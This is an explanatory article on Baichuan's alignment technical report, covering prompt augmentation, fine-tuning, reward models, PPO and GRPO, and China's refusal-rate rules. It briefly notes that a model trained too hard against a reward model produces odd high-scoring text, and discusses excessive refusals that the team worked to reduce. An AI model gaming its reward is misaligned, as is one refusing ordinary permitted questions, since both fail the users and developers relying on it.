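# The Baichuan Alignment Technical Report: how a Chinese company turned base models into assistants

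## The report, the company and the basic terms

The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* describes how the Chinese AI company Baichuan turns a raw language model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and holds a conversation. Twenty-five authors from Baichuan and Peking University posted the research paper online in October 2024 and later revised it. They divide the work into three stages. The Prompt Augmentation System (PAS) is a separate model that adds a short supplement to the user's prompt before the main model answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the main model learns to imitate example answers. In preference alignment, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

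The report gives results for three models. Baichuan-Instruct is internal to the company. Qwen2-Nova-72B starts from Qwen2-72B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama3-PBM-Nova-70B starts from Meta's Llama-3-70B. The numbers before "B" give the billions of parameters, or weights, which are the values that training adjusts. "PBM" apparently abbreviates PKU-Baichuan-MLSystemLab, the account that hosts the model. Alibaba and Meta had each made their own assistant from the same starting model, so each Nova model, unlike Baichuan-Instruct, can be compared with an assistant that differs only in its later training.

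### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. If a user types, "My landlord won't fix the heating. What should I do?", nothing in that training marks the message as a request. The model might continue with advice, or equally with another complaint or more questions like those on a housing forum.

SFT deals with most of this. The developer collects prompts with good answers, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive piece of each example answer. After enough examples, the model treats the landlord question as something to answer. But imitation shows the model one acceptable answer without showing how much worse the alternatives are. A reply that lists concrete steps and one that vaguely recommends a lawyer can both look like reasonable text.

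Preference data fills that gap. It consists of several answers to the same prompt, ranked or scored by people or a model. Baichuan samples five answers per prompt from its three strongest models. It then has a language model score or compare the answers, a method called LLM-as-judge, and drops prompts whose answers are all good or all much alike. Human annotators rank the answers to most of the remaining prompts. The company uses their rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to rankings. It is a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

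Next, the assistant writes new answers to the landlord question, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning method adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO, the older method, trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. With either method, the developer usually adds a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. This is because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a model trained too hard against it will produce odd text that scores high. Baichuan also uses model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models into one.

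The result is an instruct model. When a user asks the finished product the landlord question, PAS first appends about thirty words, perhaps a reminder to cover written notice, evidence and the local housing authority, and the instruct model then answers. Unlike the two stages listed alongside it, PAS changes the prompt rather than the main model's weights.

### What "alignment" means here

Baichuan uses "alignment" for the whole process of turning a base model into an instruct model, which is more neutrally called post-training. In AI safety research, "alignment" usually means the narrower and harder goal of building an AI system that reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when it is capable enough to do serious damage and when nobody is checking. Although the aims differ, the techniques overlap, since the same reward model that favours clear answers can also penalise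 dangerous ones.

Baichuan mostly aims to make its models useful. The chapter on key abilities covers instruction following, mathematics, reasoning, code, tool use and prompt augmentation. None of the public benchmarks the team ran tests safety. However, annotators score answers for safety along with helpfulness and fluency, and safety was one of the four dimensions on which outside product experts judged answers. The report contains very little work on deception, loss of control or resistance to manipulation.

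In the report's most revealing passage on safety, the team observes that prompts about safety, recent events or the model's own functions easily produce excessive refusals, which annoy users. To reduce them, the team strictly controls the share of refusals in the training data and writes the conditions for refusing into the prompt and the system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). The team presents this as a matter of user experience, but for a public chatbot in China it is also a regulatory matter.

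### The rules on refusals

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that is not offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their systems from generating banned content, such as material that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or discriminates. They must also give annotators clear labelling rules and check samples of the labels. Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general chatbots, must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities.

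China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set the pass mark that the Measures lack in February 2024, when it published a technical document numbered TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document sorts the risks into 31 types and sets out the tests for a provider's security assessment, two of which concern refusals. The provider builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

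The second threshold is more demanding than it seems. A company could meet the first by blocking every prompt that mentions politics, but the permitted questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and national heroes, as well as personal matters such as gender, age and health. These subjects are close to those of the forbidden questions, so a crude filter that passes one test will tend to fail the other. The model, or the filters around it, has to make fairly fine distinctions, though how fine depends partly on the provider, who writes the questions.

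Those requirements applied when Baichuan published its report. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced them on 1 November 2025 and kept both thresholds. The standard is formally only a recommendation, as the "T" indicates, but a provider preparing a filing has little reason to treat the thresholds as optional.

Baichuan's report gives no refusal rate for either kind of question, so readers can't tell how close the company's models came to these limits. The company's handling of refusals would help keep them under the 5% ceiling, whether or not the team had that ceiling in mind.

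### Baichuan and its earlier recipe

Wang Xiaochuan, formerly chief executive of the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan with several colleagues in April 2023. Within months the company had released open models and described their training. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) presented models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Wang and seven researchers from Peking University are among its authors, so the collaboration behind the 2024 report dates back to at least 2023.

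The Baichuan 2 recipe had two parts, SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model built on human preferences. For SFT, human labellers produced more than 100,000 examples. A senior annotator checked samples from each batch and rejected batches that fell short. For the reward model, the team sorted prompts into 6 broad categories, 30 narrower ones and over 200 at the finest level, and collected answers only from Baichuan 2 models of different sizes and stages. The team found that answers from open datasets and other companies' models did not improve the reward model's accuracy. By 2024, however, the company had added four open preference datasets to strengthen languages other than Chinese.

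Yang and colleagues also published how often the reward model, on which every later step depends, agreed with human judgment. When annotators were unsure which of two answers was better, the model matched their label 54.5% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 70.2% when they judged one answer "slightly better" and 81.5% when they judged it "significantly better", so even in the easy cases the model scored the worse answer higher almost one time in five.

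The reinforcement learning used ordinary PPO with four models: the assistant being trained, a frozen copy for measuring KL divergence, the reward model and the critic. The critic trained for 20 steps before the assistant started training. The weight on the KL penalty fell from 0.2 to 0.005 during training, which gave the assistant more freedom to move away from its starting point. The run took 350 iterations and didn't use prompt augmentation, GRPO or model merging.

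The 2023 paper, though, covers safety in much more detail than its successor. Ten experts with a background in internet security wrote the first prompts, then guided 50 outsourced annotators who attacked the model and produced 200,000 hostile prompts across more than 100 categories. The team trained on some of this material and used a reward model that combined helpfulness with harmlessness. It then tested the results on its own dataset of 70,000 prompts in seven categories. Nearly every chat model scored above 95% in most categories, so the only wide gap was on "sensitive topics", where Baichuan 2-13B-Chat scored 87.1%, against 61.8% for ChatGLM 2-6B, by the Chinese company Zhipu, and 53.4% for Meta's Llama 2-13B-Chat. Baichuan had the advantage of writing the test, but this is also the category in which a Chinese provider's obligations differ most from Meta's.

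Baichuan changed soon after writing the 2024 report. In early 2025 it moved its prompt engineering team into its algorithm division and dissolved the team that sold to financial firms, as TechNode (2025) reported. On 10 April 2025, in an open letter for the company's second anniversary, Wang announced that Baichuan would refocus on medicine. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) connects the decision to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had disrupted the market that January. Baichuan has since released an AI family doctor and a series of medical models. It was not immediately short of money, as Wang told reporters in January 2026 that the company held 3 billion yuan in cash and might go public as early as 2027, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Founder Signals Possible 2027 IPO* (2026).

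By July 2026 the other co-founders had all left, though the evidence is stronger for some departures than for others. Baichuan confirmed the exit of Hong Tao, who ran its commercial side, in a statement that Jiang quoted in the South China Morning Post. For most of the others, the source is a contributed trade column, TMTPost's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战*, which dates Hong's departure to December 2024, those of Jiao Ke and Chen Weipeng to March 2025, and Xie Jian's to July 2025. Ru Liyun left last. The column relies on market talk for his exit, but 中金在线's *慧辰股份双线发力AI赛道* (2026), an item on a Chinese finance portal, offers some corroboration, reporting that he has formally joined the listed company Huichen as its president.

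Chen's departure matters most here because he led model development and is apparently the Weipeng Chen listed last among the report's authors. He left five months after the report appeared. The TMTPost column blames the exits on the co-founders' near-unanimous opposition to the company's shift to medicine. That is plausible, but the column gives no source, and Baichuan said Hong left for "personal reasons".

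### Was it the first comprehensive account?

The authors call their report "the industry's first comprehensive account of alignment methodologies". Taken literally, this claim is wrong, mostly for reasons other than Baichuan 2.

OpenAI had published the basic sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO in March 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues gave the size of each dataset, the reward model's loss function and the instructions for their roughly 40 contractors. Meta's *Llama 2* paper of July 2023 covered annotation in more detail. Touvron and colleagues described 27,540 SFT examples, more than a million human comparisons and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Baichuan acknowledges that it adapted its own annotation process from the one in the *Llama 2* paper.

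Chinese developers had also published their methods. In April 2024, *ChatGLM-RLHF*, by Hou and colleagues, described how Zhipu's team collected preferences, trained a reward model, countered its bias toward long answers and kept large-scale reinforcement learning stable. *DeepSeek-V2* followed in May, reporting 1.5 million SFT examples and describing how DeepSeek used GRPO. Alibaba's *Qwen2* report came in July and described over 500,000 SFT examples, automated data synthesis and preference training. The DeepSeek and Alibaba papers have fairly short post-training sections, and the ChatGLM paper covers only RLHF, so Baichuan could reasonably claim that its report covers more than any one of the three.

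That is much harder to say about *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta released in July 2024, three months before Baichuan's report. Dubey and colleagues described six rounds of post-training, filtering data by quality and difficulty, and averaging weights across models. They discussed code, mathematics and reasoning, tool use and several other abilities separately, much as Baichuan would do, and included a long section on safety. Baichuan's report cites this paper. Perhaps Baichuan meant "first" among Chinese companies, or first to give alignment its own technical report, but its report states neither qualification.

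The report is useful even without the claim, mainly because it details operations that other developers tend to cover in a sentence. It describes how to label tens of thousands of prompts by type and route each to a suitable annotator, how to detect that two prompts are the same task in different words, and what share of the SFT data to give to mathematics (about 20%). Besides giving a ranking, annotators highlight the faulty passage and explain the error. The report also includes engineering figures for training efficiency and some account of what failed.

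Baichuan released neither its training data nor its training code, which outsiders would need to check the work. Of the three models, the abstract links to downloadable weights only for Llama3-PBM-Nova-70B. Outsiders can test that model's behaviour but cannot rebuild it. Baichuan kept Baichuan-Instruct, the model closest to its product, in-house.

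## Training data and prompt augmentation

The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose its training prompts and produced answers to them. Language models did much of the labelling, filtering and writing. People mostly wrote the first examples, ranked answers and corrected the models' mistakes.

### Choosing the prompts

The team started with real user requests and prompts from open datasets. A general-purpose model gave each prompt rough labels. The team then merged synonyms, dropped rare labels and arranged the rest in a hierarchy, which annotators refined. The final scheme has six dimensions: the ability a prompt requires, attributes of that ability, subject domain, language, difficulty, and the number of constraints. A request for an eight-line poem about autumn in Classical Chinese might count as text generation, literary, humanities,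 Classical Chinese, intermediate and simply constrained.

To apply the scheme at scale, the team trained a classifier on tens of thousands of examples, which were labeled by a vote among advanced language models, with people checking the doubtful cases. The classifier, built on Baichuan2-13B, reached 90% accuracy, against 81% for BERT, a much smaller model that Google released in 2018. Its errors still matter because the team uses the labels to assign prompts to annotators and to decide which prompts to drop.

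A well-labelled collection can still contain prompts that are nearly the same as training exercises. For example, one prompt might ask for a three-point summary of an article about football, and another for the same summary of an article about tax. An ordinary embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, will probably place these two far apart because most of their words concern football or tax.

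Lin and colleagues trained an embedding model to notice the shared template. They sorted prompts into coarse clusters and then finer ones, and looked across the fine clusters for prompts with matching templates. For this they used the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words or characters that two texts contain in the same order, along with some hand-written rules. Matching prompts became positive examples and non-matching ones negative examples for a triplet loss, which in its usual form is:

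L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, a is a prompt, p is a prompt with the same template, n is one with a different template, and m is a margin. If the football summary lies 0.9 from the tax summary and 0.4 from a football quiz, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces the loss by pulling the two summaries together and pushing the quiz away. The team says this method gave much better results than the original algorithm with only 50% of the data, but doesn't name the test, give the size of the gain, or say how well a random half of the data would have done.

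The last filter scores prompts for quality. The team sorted prompts into 20 groups and drew 30 at random from each as anchors. Several language models compared every other prompt in a group with the anchors on clarity, practicality, complexity and novelty, using a three-level scale. The combined results gave each prompt a quality label, and the team trained Quality-7B, a small model based on Baichuan2-7B, to predict these labels using little compute.

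According to Lin and colleagues, Quality-7B scores prompts far more accurately than GPT-4. They base this on 200 samples and give neither model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be five or six points either way. It would also help to know who labelled the samples. If the labels came from the same panel of models that produced the training data, Quality-7B had an advantage over GPT-4 because it was trained to reproduce that panel's judgments.

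### Producing the answers

As with the preference data, annotators rank several model-written answers to most prompts. If even the best answer falls short, an annotator rewrites it, which produces an SFT example as well as a ranking. A model may write a critique for the annotator to work from, or evaluators may list the faults in a sample of the data so that a model can find and fix similar faults in the rest.

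Few annotators can write an excellent essay or expert advertising copy on demand. For such tasks, the team collects existing texts, including model essays and popular posts, and has a language model write the instruction each text would answer. Lin and colleagues call this method instruction back-translation.

"Response reversal" extends the idea to prompts with many constraints. An invented example starts with this passage: "Green tea and black tea come from the same plant. Black tea leaves oxidise and darken before they dry, whereas early heating stops that reaction in green tea. A cut apple browns on the counter for much the same reason." A model might first propose the prompt "Explain the difference between green and black tea." A second model, the inspector, lists what this prompt leaves out: the passage has three sentences, opens with what the teas share and closes with a comparison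 from the kitchen. The revised prompt is: "In exactly three sentences, explain why green and black tea differ. Begin with what they have in common and end with a comparison to something in a kitchen."

The loop repeats until the prompt covers every constraint that the inspector can find in the text. This nearly guarantees that the answer satisfies the prompt, which is hard to achieve when an annotator or a model has to write to a long list of demands. The drawback is that the method finds only constraints that good writers happen to follow, while users also ask for awkward things, such as a table without numbers or a reply that avoids a common word.

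Baichuan uses several models to add constraints to existing prompts from a list of more than 30 types, and a separate model to check the results. The team also generates "textbook" examples, which explain how to read a complex instruction, where people usually go wrong, and why a good answer takes the form it does.

### Recipes for particular skills

Mathematics makes up about a fifth of the SFT data, which the team samples evenly from primary school to university and across more than 1,000 "knowledge points". Many published solutions skip steps, so a language model expands them into full working. The model often reaches the wrong result without a reference answer, but it may invent reasoning to justify a misprint if it is given one. The team therefore tells the model that the reference has a 95% probability of being correct, so that it can still disagree. Lin and colleagues say this reduces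 faulty reasoning, but they don't compare it with other percentages or with no warning. A later step removes any mention of the reference, since the finished assistant won't have one.

Code prompts come in four levels of difficulty, and the team discards the hardest. These problems often exceed the model's abilities or need more context than the prompt contains, so the model tends to make things up and people struggle to catch the errors. Discarding them avoids training on confident mistakes, but annotators' ability to check answers then limits what the model learns from examples. This limit matters more as models improve. When a model wrote a harder follow-up question and answered it, evaluators often found the new exchange more useful than the original human-provided answer.

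The team also cut general questions about programming by 80%, because these test knowledge more than coding skill. For logical reasoning, it found that removing some easy examples helped, but removing too many hurt. It collected trick questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd puzzles, after finding the existing open collection poor. For tool use, it generated dialogues ranging from a single call to long tasks with several tools, and included near-copies of existing tools so the model would learn to tell similar tools apart.

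### Teaching the model when to refuse

If most SFT prompts that mention poison are paired with refusals, the model may learn to refuse whenever the word appears, even when a parent asks whether a berry their child swallowed is poisonous. Baichuan caps refusals and writes down the conditions for refusing, so the model can learn to follow a stated rule instead. An operator can also change the rule without retraining the model.

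Reducing refusals can produce more harmful answers as well as more useful ones. When users ask about recent events or the model's own functions, a refusal may also be the honest answer. A model that has no information about yesterday's election result should say so, and training it to refuse less could make it guess more often.

The team doesn't disclose the share of refusals it settled on, or measure whether harmful answers and invented facts became more common after the change. It also doesn't test how the model behaves without the system message, which anyone who downloads Llama3-PBM-Nova-70B can leave out. A model trained to follow limits set in that message may behave differently when they are missing.

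### How PAS works

Baichuan handles style in much the same way. Some people want a short answer and others a detailed one, so the team adds style descriptions to training prompts instead of forcing the model to settle on one manner. PAS automates this for live users. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PAS*, a paper that Baichuan and Peking University published that July, define it in two steps:

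p_c = M_p(p)

r = M(p + p_c)

Here p is the user's prompt, p_c is the supplement the PAS model M_p writes, and r is the main model M's answer to both. PAS changes neither p nor M, so one PAS model can work with many main models, including those a company can reach only through another firm's interface. A prompt rewriter would replace p, so the main model might never receive the user's own words. A rewriter would also have to reproduce any long document the user pastes in, while the PAS output stays short.

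A supplement can contain product requirements, optional suggestions based on the user's apparent intent, or instructions about format. When the answer is based on search results, the supplement has to stay within what the search found. The PAS model is instructed not to answer the question and to keep the supplement to about 30 words.

For the October report, the team trained a 33-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 examples. The July paper used the same number to train 7-billion-parameter models. Its prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A language model wrote a supplement for each prompt, guided by four or five examples per category, and a checking step sent bad supplements back for another attempt. Baichuan supplied the guiding examples, and people wrote the first ones, according to the October report, so Zheng and colleagues overstate when they describe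 the process as free of human labour.

The July paper's best illustration is a riddle that asks how many birds are on the ground after someone shoots one dead out of ten in a tree. The answer is one. The familiar version asks how many remain in the tree, and the answer is none, because the noise scares the others away. GPT got the riddle wrong on its own, but reasoned its way to the right answer after PAS added a warning that the question contained a logical trap. PAS didn't change the question or give the solution, but the small model had to detect the trap first. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often PAS adds such warnings to questions that contain no trap.

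Other supplements change the content of the answer. One user asked how to bring about regime change in an undemocratic state such as North Korea. Without PAS, the model listed ten approaches, including military action as a last resort. When PAS added a suggestion to consider nonviolent resistance and civil society, the list no longer included military action. Zheng and colleagues present this as a gain in safety. It also narrows a political answer without refusing, so counting refusals would not detect it.

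### What the PAS experiments found

Zheng and colleagues tested PAS on six main models. One of their benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, measures how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's answer to one from a fixed GPT-4 model. Judges tend to favor long answers, so a length-controlled version of the score corrects for this. The table gives both scores, without and with a PAS model based on Qwen2-7B.

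| Main model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (April 2024) | 46.1 → 65.3 | 55.0 → 56.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 50.0 → 65.9 | 50.0 → 53.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 → 34.1 | 30.2 → 40.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.2 → 15.8 | 19.3 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 31.7 → 45.5 | 39.2 → 44.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 33.2 → 45.0 | 34.4 → 40.5 |
| Average | 31.0 → 45.4 | 38.0 → 43.2 |

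The average gain falls from 14.4 points to 5.2 after controlling for length. For GPT-4-turbo it falls from 19.2 points to 1.5 (slightly different scores in another of the paper's tables give gains of 19.7 and 2.1). PAS seems to improve answers, but most of its apparent advantage on this benchmark comes from making them longer. The paper's headline gain of 8 points averages both versions of AlpacaEval with a third benchmark, Arena-Hard. Without the AlpacaEval version that doesn't control for length, it would be 4.8.

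In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether blood pressure rises or falls with blood loss. Without PAS, the model correctly answers that it usually falls and briefly explains why. PAS adds a request for a detailed physiological analysis, and the model provides one. Some users would welcome the extra detail, but others would want only a one-word answer.

PAS's lead over BPO, an earlier prompt rewriter, is also smaller when both are built on the same model. PAS beats BPO by 6.1 points on average, but with a newer underlying model. When Zheng and colleagues built PAS on Llama-2-7B, as BPO was, the lead shrank to 3.4 points, and to 0.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. With this version of PAS, GPT-4-turbo's length-controlled score was a point lower than with no supplement. Much of the difference between the systems may therefore come from the model that writes the extra text, and less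 from appending text to the prompt instead of rewriting it.

The paper reports two ablations on the training data. Choosing prompts at random instead of by quality lowered scores by 1.8 points, and skipping the check on supplements lowered them by 3.8. The second figure is more reliable. For two of the six main models, the paper gives identical benchmark scores in both experiments but different averages, apparently because someone copied the wrong rows into the first experiment's results.

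In human evaluation, the share of answers with full marks rose from 16.5% to 27.9%, averaged over eight categories. Zheng and colleagues give no sample sizes, but some can be guessed from the percentages. The percentages for "subjective advice" fit 14 questions, with full marks rising from five answers to six, and those for "subjective recommendation" fit only five questions. The rise for industry knowledge, from 20.7% to 40.2%, is firmer because the percentages suggest a larger sample of 87 questions. The October report doesn't compare benchmark scores with and without the 33B model, so outsiders can't tell whether the larger PAS does better.

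### Later evidence on rewriting prompts

Later researchers have mostly studied rewriters, with mixed results. In *P-Aligner*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite instructions. It beat BPO by an average of 28 percentage points when GPT-4-turbo answered. Those are raw win rates, so the same preference for longer answers may have affected them.

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, took prompts from real chatbot conversations that had left users dissatisfied. GPT-4o rewrote and answered them, and its new answers beat the old ones about 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o itself. Part of that margin probably came from GPT-4o being a stronger chatbot. When Llama-3-8B rewrote and answered the prompts, its answers won only 36% of the time. Human reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that 74% strongly preserved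 the user's intent. Many of the failures involved requests for explicit or inappropriate writing, which the rewriter turned into more acceptable and often quite different ones.

A rewriter can also change the task by accident. In *TAPR*, Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) asked a small untrained model to improve a one-word instruction for school mathematics problems. It produced a request for a Python function that adds even numbers, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 11.9%. Training the rewriter with GRPO raised accuracy to 83.6%, barely higher than with the original instruction. In another run, the trained rewriter turned "Summarize the text" into a request for a family-friendly joke, and the main model responded to every article with a joke. Appending a supplement offers some protection because the original instruction stays in the prompt.

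The best evidence from ordinary users comes from an experiment with images. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people try to reproduce a picture with one of OpenAI's image generators. When GPT-4 rewrote prompts without the users seeing it, 58% of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 was lost. The participants knew exactly what they wanted and could learn from each attempt, so the extra detail hindered them. PAS might do better with someone who asks a vague question once.

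Stronger models may also benefit less from prompt augmentation. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tried four kinds of automatic prompt optimiser on recent reasoning models and found no significant gains in accuracy, except on a financial task where one optimiser improved GPT-6's score. About a quarter of that gain came from working out the judge's scoring rules. The test sets were small, and the study optimised one prompt per task, whereas PAS supplements each user's message, so the result applies to PAS only indirectly. Still, it is consistent with the PAS experiment, where the two strongest main models gained least once length was controlled for.

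## Reward model, reinforcement learning and model merging

### Collecting the preferences

For preference data, Lin and colleagues keep only prompts in Chinese and English, the languages their annotators can handle. They generate the five answers per prompt with settings that allow a lot of variety, then remove near-duplicates with a filter based on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap.

Language-model judges, which the team calls AutoRators, do the next round of filtering in three ways. For writing and open questions, a judge gives each answer an absolute score. For mathematics and reasoning, it compares two answers and checks whether they reach the same result by similar reasoning. If the dataset includes a reference answer, the judge scores each response against it. For some mathematics and reasoning prompts with reference answers, the team found the judge's scores good enough to use without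 human ranking.

For the remaining prompts, annotators give each answer absolute scores as well as a rank. But two of the open datasets that Baichuan adds, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and the Reddit-based SHP, record only which answer people preferred.

### Why rankings aren't enough

The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers one answer to another at σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Lin and colleagues found that a reward model trained on this alone can overfit before it has gone through the data once, and can produce the wrong gaps between scores. The gap between a perfect answer and a bad one may be smaller than the gap between two bad ones, which gives the assistant a shortcut to high scores.

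Their loss therefore adds the squared errors against the annotators' absolute scores:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + α[(r_w − s_w)² + (r_l − s_l)²]

Here r_w and r_l are the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, s_w and s_l are the annotators' normalised scores, and α is the weight of the correction. α is 0 for data without absolute scores.

An invented example shows what the correction does. Two reward models score the same three answers:

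| | Annotators | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mediocre answer | −1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Poor answer | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Bradley-Terry loss over the three pairs | | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Added loss with α = 0.1 | | 1.25 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage of the mediocre answer | | +0.54 | −0.54 |

Both models rank the answers correctly, and the score gaps between pairs are 0.5, 3 and 3.5 in both, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both. But model A scores the mediocre answer 2.5 too high. The squared error, 6.25, counts twice because the answer appears in two pairs, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 1.25.

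GRPO normally subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. As the last row shows, the mediocre answer scores above average with model A, so training makes it more likely, but below average with model B, so training makes it less likely.

In principle, rankings could also show how far apart two answers are. If many people compared the same two answers, a 95% majority would imply a gap of about 3 and a 62% majority a gap of 0.5. But with one ranking per prompt, the data contains only the order. Asking one annotator for a score is much cheaper than asking dozens to vote, although one person's scores may be inconsistent from day to day.

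Lin and colleagues say that the new loss makes the reward model "more robust", but they give neither the value of α nor any accuracy figure. The Baichuan 2 paper did report how often its reward model agreed with people. On 7 November 2024, a user called cingti asked about the loss formula in *equation (1) in the paper*, a post on the model's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. cingti wanted to know why the last term used the score of the preferred answer instead of the rejected one. The report now correctly uses the rejected answer's score.

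### PPO and GRPO at work

Both methods change the probability of each token according to the answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. In PPO, the critic predicts the expected score. Roughly, if the critic predicts 0.5 and the answer scores 2, the advantage is +1.5.

PPO then limits the size of the step. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the assistant wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises:

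min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

With ε at 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

The critic is usually about as large as the assistant, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaced the critic with a group of answers to the same prompt:

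A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in answer i gets the same advantage, and the clipping stays.

Lin and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on three tests of how well a model follows instructions. GRPO scored 3.7% higher on FollowBench, 1.0% higher on CFBench and 0.5% lower on SysBench, and it saved nearly half the training resources. They don't give the underlying scores or say whether they repeated the runs, so the differences may be noise, and the saving is the better reason for choosing GRPO.

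The Baichuan Alignment Technical Report also states that GRPO beat DPO and KTO while using only marginally more resources, but it gives no numbers. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and KTO on answers labelled good or bad. Neither has to generate and score new answers during training, as GRPO does, so such a small difference in resources would be surprising.

Training examples vary in length, and padding the short ones had left only 10% of the tokens in a batch useful. Packing several examples into one sequence, while preventing the model from reading across their boundaries, raised the useful share to 98%. The team also stored intermediate results once every few layers instead of at each layer, and recomputed the rest when needed. This cut the minimum number of GPUs needed to train a model of more than 70 billion parameters on 16,000-token sequences from 128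 to 40.

### Is three answers per prompt enough?

Other Chinese laboratories were also using GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) records that DeepSeek used it for both DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models first with DPO, on about 150,000 pairs, and then with GRPO. Baichuan sampled only 3 answers per question, while Alibaba sampled 8 and DeepSeek sampled 64 for DeepSeekMath. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

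The usual normalisation of three scores keeps only their order and the middle score's position between the best and the worst. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce the same advantages as 1, 2 and 3, so a difference that may be noise affects training as much as a real one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the normalisation keeps only which answer scored higher. If Baichuan used the usual formula, its squared-error term was a good choice, because model A gets the middle answer's position wrong.

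With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard questions, because the standard deviation is largest when half the answers are right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. It identifies a second bias in GRPO's division by answer length, which favours short answers among the correct ones and gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones.

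Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how much a small group of answers shrinks the update when each answer is graded right or wrong. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the assistant learns nothing from them. A group of eight delivers on average 93% of the update that a very large group would on a prompt the assistant solves half the time, and 54% on a prompt it solves 5% of the time. For a group of three, their formula gives 71% and 31%.

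Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that small groups can also undervalue success on hard problems. Suppose the assistant solves a problem 10% of the time. Before division by the standard deviation, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.9. But a group of three that contains both right and wrong answers has an average reward of at least 0.33, so a correct answer gets at most 0.67. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

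Baichuan's reward model gives graded scores, which rarely tie, so those two results apply to it only loosely. A noisy average is probably the bigger problem. If an answer is good but the other two are excellent, GRPO will make the good answer less likely. *MC-GRPO* (2026) tested groups of two, four and eight and found that using the median as the baseline helped most in the smallest groups.

Some evidence also suggests that small groups work well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a study called "It Takes Two", in which groups of two answers matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between better and worse answers, which doesn't require an accurate average. Using three answers may therefore have been a sensible way to save compute, though Baichuan reports no comparison with larger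 groups.

### Merging models before reinforcement learning

Baichuan's fine-tuning runs produced many versions of each model, and a version that improved in one field often got worse in another. Lin and colleagues call this the "seesaw effect". To counter it, they combined the weights of the best version for each field.

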